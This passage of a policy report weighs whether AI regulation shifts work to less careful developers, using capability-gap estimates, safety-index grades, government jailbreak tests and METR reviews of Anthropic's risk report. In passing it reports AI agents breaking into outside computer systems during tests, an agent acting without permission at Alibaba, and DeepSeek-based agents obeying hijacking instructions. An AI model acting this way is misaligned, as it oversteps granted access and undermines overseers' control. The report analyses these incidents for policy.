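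Nobody has published good data on whether the customers who left came back. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, but the OpenRouter figures stop just before that. The restored model also had a new filter, which blocked more harmless coding requests and passed them to an older model. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained within days that Fable 5 had got worse. A customer who stayed away in July might have been avoiding the filter, the government or both.

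Of the foreign governments' reactions, Austria's is the best documented. Austria invited Anthropic to Europe but did not propose replacing Claude with an open model. Toma writes that the order disrupted businesses and governments across Europe, but gives no figures.

The June order was a security measure, not a safety law. It came without notice, applied to one company and ended in less than three weeks. Customers who wanted another frontier model could go to OpenAI or Google, or wait. If a law had withdrawn the newest models of every closed developer for a year, open models would have been much more attractive. More customers might therefore switch under such a law than did after the order. The order is also a poor guide to the effects of laws such as SB 53, which don't withdraw any models.

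### How far behind open models are

Customers can replace a closed model only if an open one can do the same work. Epoch AI estimated how many months open models trailed the best models on each day from January to late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It would be six months if the open model had to score higher than the closed one, not just come within the margin of error.

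The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models. The table gives other estimates from 2026, including two from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and one from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Who measured | What they measured | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January–May | Overall ability | 4 months |
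| CAISI, July | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Kimi K3 seemed to come closer in July. It scored 57 on an index of economically useful tasks, compared with 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Axios reported that Kimi K3 beat both at building the visible parts of websites.

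Lambert (2026) points out in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number can hide large differences between tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent on the private software-translation test that DeepSeek's model had struggled with. In June, a customer with demanding software work was therefore probably better off going back to Opus 4.8 than switching to GLM-5.2.

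A rule that delays every closed model shortens this gap, just as it would shorten the American lead. If the gap is four months, closed models stay ahead after a three-month delay, but a five-month delay makes an open model the best available, unless open developers slow down too. For work where the gap is seven months, closed models would still be two months ahead after a five-month delay.

Criminals may not need the best model, so the gap between open and closed models gives less protection against misuse. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to find and repair weaknesses with the best closed models before open models catch up. A rule that delayed closed models for everyone would shorten that time. Exempting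 trusted defenders from the delay, much as Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos 5, would preserve most of it.

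## Whether the developers who gain are less careful

A company that replaces a regulated model with a Chinese open-weight one makes AI more dangerous only if the Chinese developer took fewer precautions or its model is easier to misuse. The same is true when an unregulated rival catches up with a regulated leader. It is hard for outsiders to judge how careful a developer is, because developers take most precautions internally and choose what to disclose.

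| Sign of care | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Which dangers a developer tests for and what it promises to do about them | Whether staff follow it, and whether managers can overrule it |
| Outside testing before release | What independent experts found in the time they had | Use of the model inside the company before the test |
| Measured safeguards | How often a model refuses harmful requests | Tricks nobody tried, and whether the answers would have helped |
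| Security of model weights | How hard the model would be to steal | Almost everything, since developers rarely disclose it |
| Incident reports | What went wrong and how the developer responded | Incidents nobody noticed or disclosed |

Even a good outside test can leave the main question unanswered. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. The tasks weren't hard enough to show the limits of what the model could do. METR said that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

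Incident reports can make a careful developer look worse than a careless one, because a developer that never looks for incidents may have none to report. After Claude models broke into outside computer systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth. The first search had missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

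### Grades for nine companies

The broadest comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute converted the grades to points, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them. The table shows the overall scores, the grades in two of the areas, and each company's position on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

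| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Signed |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | C | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C+ | C | Signed |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | D- | Refused |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C- | No public position |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- | No public position |
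| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D- | F | Signed the safety chapter |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | No public position |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | Signed |

The top three companies are American and no Chinese company reached 0.9, which supports the displacement argument. But xAI scored below two of the Chinese companies, and Mistral came last even though it is based in the region with the strictest AI law. The effect of displacement therefore depends on which company loses the work and which gains it. Moving work from Anthropic to DeepSeek would lower the score of the company doing it by 2.19 points. Moving it from Meta to Z.ai would lower the score by only 0.44, and moving it from xAI to Alibaba would raise it by 0.22. If the AI Act drove customers from Mistral to Google, the score would rise by 1.68.

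The Chinese companies do worst in risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside review. Z.ai and Alibaba are more than two points behind OpenAI there. In current harms, which covers results on safety benchmarks and the record of real incidents, they are about 0.3 points behind OpenAI and ahead of Meta. Part of the gap in risk assessment may come from what companies publish. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) found that China's centralised approach limits public transparency and outside oversight, so a Chinese developer may have shown regulators test results that the graders never saw. But Chinese law mostly concerns content, so those tests may not have covered weapons or loss of control.

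The institute takes companies' official reports as true, and it couldn't grade the security of model weights. One of its 37 indicators records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another records whether the company endorsed the ban on superintelligence that the institute campaigns for. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, isn't in the index, although it is one of the companies most likely to gain if American developers slow down.

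### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, tests models itself, so it doesn't have to rely on what developers publish. Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, the evaluation was part of President Trump's AI Action Plan, which calls for federal evaluations of foreign AI.

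NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

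This is some of the best evidence that work could move to a less careful developer, but the difference in danger may be smaller than the difference in refusals. Suppose one model answers 94 percent of requests for help with a cyberattack and its help works 5 percent of the time, while another answers 8 percent and its help works half the time. Out of 100 requests, the first model leads to 4.7 successful attacks and the second to 4. If the first model became as capable as the second without better safeguards, it would lead to 47. DeepSeek's weaker abilities may have partly offset its weaker safeguards in 2025, but this effect will shrink as Chinese models improve.

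CAISI's work on Moonshot's models is less useful for judging how careful the developer is. NIST describes tests of Kimi K2 Thinking in hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, and the joint UK AISI / CAISI assessment of Kimi K3 measured its hacking ability. How well a model hacks doesn't show how careful its developer is.

### Chinese frameworks for catastrophic risk

Chinese institutions have also written about the dangers that worry Western developers. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a risk management framework for frontier AI. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. It sets red lines that models must not cross and yellow lines as early warnings.

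The framework resembles those of American companies, but it doesn't bind the Chinese companies that would gain from American rules. The Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had published no framework of their own. Z.ai had promised one when it signed a voluntary pledge at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. Mistral signed the same pledge and hasn't published one either. Z.ai's chief executive has, however, endorsed the call to prohibit superintelligence, which no head of the other eight companies has done.

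### What signing the EU code says about a company

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of models with systemic risk agree to write a safety framework, assess and reduce each model's risks, protect its weights, and explain in a report how they intend it to behave. CSIS points out that the Act doesn't require outside evaluations. The code asks for them, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator.

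Signatories must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and update the report every four weeks until they resolve the problem. California's SB 53 is narrower, because it counts a theft of model weights or a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

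Signing is a poor guide to how careful a developer is. The four companies that signed in full average 1.82 in the Future of Life Institute's index, compared with 1.32 for Meta. Mistral, one of the four, scored only a quarter as much as Meta, while the other three average 2.32. xAI accepted the safety chapter and scored half as much as Meta. Mistral may have a framework that the public hasn't seen, since signatories can submit one to the Commission without publishing it in full.

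Meta has been fairly open in other ways. It published a safety framework, answered the institute's survey and let outsiders examine the risks from AI agents inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Meta along with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A government that judged how careful developers are by whether they signed would therefore be too harsh on Meta and too trusting of Mistral and xAI.

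### How careful the leaders are

The displacement argument assumes that the developers who would lose work are careful. The most detailed outside evidence concerns Anthropic, which has the highest score in the index. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend.

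Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

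If limited capabilities keep this risk low at Anthropic, they should also keep it low at a developer whose models are months behind, even one with worse safeguards. Displacement would then add little risk of this kind today. It could add much more once models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, because preventing one would then depend on developers' precautions. Displacement could already increase harm from misuse, however, because people can do harm with today's models if safeguards are missing.

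METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also disagreed with Anthropic about a warning sign. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from AI doing AI research was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion on the same subject.

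Some of the evidence against Anthropic comes from its own disclosures. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists lapses that the company disclosed, including a case in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources, and a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. After the summer's break-ins, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged "a failure of operational security". These admissions show that the leading company makes serious mistakes, but not whether it makes more than companies that disclose less.

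METR had limited independence in this work. Its October review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, without payment and with ten business days of access, and Anthropic could edit the summary. In November METR published a much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. No Chinese developer took part in METR's study of risks inside companies, so nobody knows whether a similar review of DeepSeek would find much worse.

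### What a difference in care does to the sum

The important figure in the risk formula is the ratio of r(abroad) to r(before), which is the risk per unit of work abroad divided by the risk per unit at home before the rule. In the earlier example, total risk started at 100 and a rule drove away a tenth of the work. The table shows the total risk after a strong rule, which cuts the risk of the remaining work by 20 percent, and after a weak rule, which cuts it by 2 percent.

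| Risk abroad compared with home | Strong rule, half the lost work reappears | Strong rule, all reappears | Weak rule, half reappears | Weak rule, all reappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times | 76 | 80 | 92.2 | 96.2 |
| Equal | 77 | 82 | 93.2 | 98.2 |
| 1.2 times | 78 | 84 | 94.2 | 100.2 |
| 3 times | 87 | 102 | 103.2 | 118.2 |

If developers abroad are only 20 percent riskier, the rule does harm in just one case, when it is weak and all the lost work reappears there, and even then the harm is tiny. Opponents of regulation therefore need to show that developers abroad are much less careful, especially if the rule is strong.

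Nobody has measured this ratio. Anthropic's index score is 5.7 times DeepSeek's, but the scores are averages of letter grades, so their ratio doesn't measure relative risk. CAISI's jailbreak test gives a ratio of about 12, which would make even the strong rule harmful if half the work reappeared. But that test covered one kind of misuse in models from 2025 and didn't measure how useful the answers were. The ratio probably differs between dangers. It could be well above 1 for misuse, especially of open-weight models, which nobody can recall, and close to 1 today for models escaping their developers' control.

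### Why the difference may not last

Competition can make careful developers less careful. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic now makes a pause depend partly on what its competitors do, and OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. In the institute's summary, Russell says that companies have abandoned commitments to release new systems only with adequate safety measures. A careless newcomer could therefore lower the leaders' standards even if it took no customers from them.

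A binding rule would stop the companies it covers from loosening their precautions in this way. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have built a lasting replacement.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that a company can also raise the standard for everyone by showing that it can build AI responsibly, a strategy he calls a "race to the top". In a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, he argued that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. If Amodei is right, a rule that made Anthropic lose its lead could make other developers less careful, even if no work moved to them.

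Amodei points to steps that cost Anthropic money, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons. Calvin criticizes Anthropic for, among other things, abandoning its commitment to pause, and one of the index's reviewers thought this retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. So Anthropic may well influence its rivals, but it can lower their standards as well as raise them.

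Laws seem to have had some effect on what companies write down. The five American companies in the index published or updated fuller safety frameworks as European and American compliance deadlines approached. This is only modest evidence of greater care, because a company can write a weaker document for the regulator than for itself. Calvin accuses Anthropic of doing this, saying its compliance framework has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

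Accidents can also change behaviour. In August, the month after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). After an agent acted without permission at Alibaba, the index's reviewers credited the company with handling the incident properly. Alibaba's response suggests that developers outside the reach of American rules can also learn from accidents, although waiting for them is a dangerous way to improve safety.

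Large customers can demand more care before anything goes wrong. According to NIST, CAISI has agreed to help evaluate AI models that the American government may buy. This gives suppliers a reason to prepare for the tests, but Chinese developers have little hope of selling to it. The EU has more influence over them, because the AI Act applies to any model they offer in Europe. If Z.ai improved a model's safeguards for European customers and released the same weights everywhere, users outside Europe would also get the safer model, unless they removed the safeguards.
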